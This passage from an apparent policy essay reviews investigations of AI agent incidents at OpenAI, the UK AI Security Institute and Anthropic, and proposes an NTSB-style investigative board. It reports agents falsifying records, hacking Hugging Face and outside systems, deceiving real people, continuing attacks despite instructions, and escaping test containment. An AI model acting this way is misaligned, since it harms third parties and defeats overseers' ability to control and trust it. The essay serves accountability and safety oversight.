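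Crime laboratories protect evidence by sealing it and recording everyone who handles it. An AI developer could similarly send each log entry immediately to a store that its agents cannot reach. That would prevent later editing, but it would not have prevented the falsification METR found, because those entries were already false when the system recorded them. Investigators also need a second record from an independent source, such as the network's log of data leaving a machine. In Colorado, for example, a reviewer caught Missy Woods in 2018 by comparing her figures with the instrument's data.

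### Using AI to read the evidence

Three people could not have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 975 million words, which would take one person reading 250 words a minute more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked as best they could.

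Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents under investigation, and almost all the rest were copies of an internal research model. METR noticed no deliberate lying by its AI readers but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

METR did find ordinary mistakes. One AI reader overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR is therefore less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, but it could not have covered so much material in the time available without AI.

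A permanent investigative body could prepare for this problem by testing its AI readers on records that experts had already judged, as suggested earlier for AI markers. It could also use models from two companies and have people examine the transcripts where the models disagreed. Three investigators with six days on site had little time to build such a system.

### Who decided what to investigate

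OpenAI wrote its own account of the incident, drawing partly on METR's. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's account left the most important questions mostly unanswered and showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He was far more impressed by METR's work, but METR had no mandate to answer those questions.

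METR's terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation, its planned remedies, and anything that happened before or after the chosen dates. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message channels in training since May, and that they kept compromising its own systems after 13 July. METR's findings therefore cannot settle whether managers had enough warning to prevent the attack.

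The investigators acknowledged these limits. METR had published an outline of how to investigate such incidents the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. Compared with that outline, the inquiry left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not question or run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts investigating the worst incidents to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

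OpenAI also had some control over what METR published. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

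In OpenAI's favour, it twice invited the investigators back to address gaps in its own evidence, and it let them use its models ten times as fast as before. It could have ended the inquiry after two days and 285 transcripts, and METR's only recourse would have been to object publicly.

Anthropic has since offered METR broader terms. The company found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. Anthropic says METR's inquiry into the incidents will run for eight weeks, may be extended, and will cover transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

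While preparing for the inquiry, Anthropic's staff collected transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the company's first search had missed. That search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found only three incidents. The missed set contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. It had first called them closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

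### The incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test of seven models on security challenges in simulated networks. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, including attempts to deceive real people and to compromise real software. The institute found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs with these actions to its Mythos 5, which took them in 21 percent of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The overall rate of 8 percent therefore describes none of the models well.

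On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The institute had to rely on this monitoring because it had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July, so containment took up to three days from the first unsanctioned action. The most serious attempt failed because a software developer outside the institute recognised the danger and refused to cooperate.

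AISI named several causes. The agents pursued their task persistently, and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, much as OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the information they needed. Nobody had specifically told them not to deceive people or misuse their internet access.

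The institute had deliberately allowed that access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. It admits it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. Under its terms at OpenAI, METR could not examine such decisions.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised to tighten its controls on internet access, monitor tests as they run, and reassess how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made these changes. It could then resume most of its testing. During the pause, which lasted about two months, it did not run the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous new ability. Colorado's laboratories had the same problem when they took scientists off new cases to review Woods's old ones.

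By the time it disclosed the incident, AISI had also searched about 40,000 transcripts from past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Its researchers later tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They recreated the most serious episode in a simulation and gave the model up to 16 additional pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run, although by then it usually said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm someone. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent), though with so few runs the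 true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

These results make a simple misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. They also show that investigators of AI incidents can rerun the same model with one condition changed, which air accident investigators cannot do with a flight crew. To do this, they need the developer to keep the model and let them run it, which OpenAI did not do with its research model. They also need a convincing simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it too often recognised that the situation was simulated.

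### Why a public tester needed a private reviewer

In August AISI announced plans to work with METR on an independent review, though they had not yet agreed on its scope. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI has been sharing transcripts and access with METR, so the review has begun. By early December, more than four months after the incident, METR had published no findings from it.

The institute was right to want an outside opinion, because it had chosen to give the agents internet access and could not be the only judge of whether that was reasonable. Britain has independent public investigators for air, sea and rail accidents, but not for AI. AISI's American counterpart has the expertise, but administration officials had told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

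METR has the technical skill to investigate, and as a private organisation it does not answer to the ministers who fund AISI. But it cannot compel AISI, or the companies whose models were involved, to hand over anything. Because METR is examining incidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, a mistake in its methods could affect all three inquiries, and few other groups have the access to notice it. English police similarly depend on one laboratory company, Eurofins.

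METR's other recent work shows how much its publications can depend on a company's consent. Anthropic could veto a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it removed nothing. Anthropic did remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing, but readers cannot check those conclusions.

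The British government therefore pays for a body to test AI but has no independent investigator to call on when a test goes wrong. The public learned about the incident within about a week because AISI chose to be open, but a less open institute could have investigated itself and published nothing.

### The transport board as a model

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and the more serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It has about 445 staff and a budget of $145 million. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes the safety rules for aviation and certifies aircraft. The table compares the NTSB's powers with METR's position at OpenAI.

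| | METR's inquiry at OpenAI | An NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | OpenAI agreed to it | The law and the board decide |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | The board decides |
| Evidence | Records OpenAI supplied on request | The board can inspect records and equipment and issue subpoenas |
| Time | Six days on the premises | Often one to two years for a major accident |
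| Funding | No payment, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | Congress |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The board publishes its findings and recommendations |

The board still relies on industry for technical knowledge. It invites manufacturers and airlines to take part in an investigation, but it leads the work, keeps their lawyers out and decides on the probable cause itself. An AI board could use a developer's engineers in the same way. The law also bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. The board cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, so its influence comes largely from publishing them.

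The board's independence has limits. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for fixed terms, with no more than three from the same party. Even so, the White House removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. A law creating an AI board would need to state when a president may dismiss its members, and a court might strike down even that provision.

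An AI board could be much smaller than the NTSB. Ten full inquiries a year, each occupying five people for six months, would require 25 investigators. They would cost about $8.8 million a year at $350,000 each, the figure the Institute for Progress assumes for the US testing centre. Computing would add $4 million if each inquiry used as much as METR's. The total, before support staff and offices, would be less than a tenth of the NTSB's budget. Recruiting 25 people who could do METR's work would probably be harder than finding the money.

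Such a board would also need someone to report incidents to it. A plane crash is hard to miss, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover what had happened in its January test. The NTSB can also rely on flight recorders, which aviation rules require airliners to carry and the crew cannot easily rewrite. An AI board would need similar rules on what developers record, how long they keep it and where they store it.

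### Who receives reports and who can look for causes

Governments have done more to collect reports of AI incidents than to investigate them. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as one only if someone dies or is injured, which did not happen in either July case.

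California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's incident might qualify because its agents falsified records, but the company could argue that they were only trying to fool an automatic marker. From 2027, the state office that receives the reports must publish an anonymised summary of them each year, which should give the first official count. The law does not task the office with establishing causes.

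New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it does not take effect until January 2027. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office's staffing will determine whether it can investigate them or only file them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, whose safety unit has about 40 staff. Under the Code of Practice, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Providers of high-risk systems must report to national authorities once the postponed rules for those systems take effect.

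The AI Office can also demand information and access to a model, so of all these recipients it has the powers closest to an investigator's. It is less clear whether those powers cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a simpler case, because OpenAI has released it to the public.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel evidence too. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, in an investigation that began in the summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

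The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may learn why an incident happened only where the cause bears on a possible violation. It usually keeps its investigations confidential. The threat of penalties can also make a company more cautious about what it tells a voluntary investigator such as METR, because the FTC can read METR's report. The NTSB's rule on lawsuits reduces a similar problem in aviation.

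A Senate subcommittee can demand answers about management decisions, including those outside METR's terms. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee planned to investigate its role in the Hugging Face attack and sent it 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the subcommittee about AI agent incidents (Painter, 2026). The subcommittee has no laboratory and few technical staff, so it needs organisations like METR to interpret what it receives.

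The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news coverage. One entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), covers incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic and has an AI-generated summary. Entries like this can help researchers notice trends, but they contain only what journalists have found out.

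The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would bring incident reporting into federal law, but the bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. More reporting would mean more incidents to investigate. The Decoder reports that METR's list already includes 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. The 25-person board in the earlier example would need more than four years to examine them all, so it would have to choose the most serious and explain why it had left out the rest.
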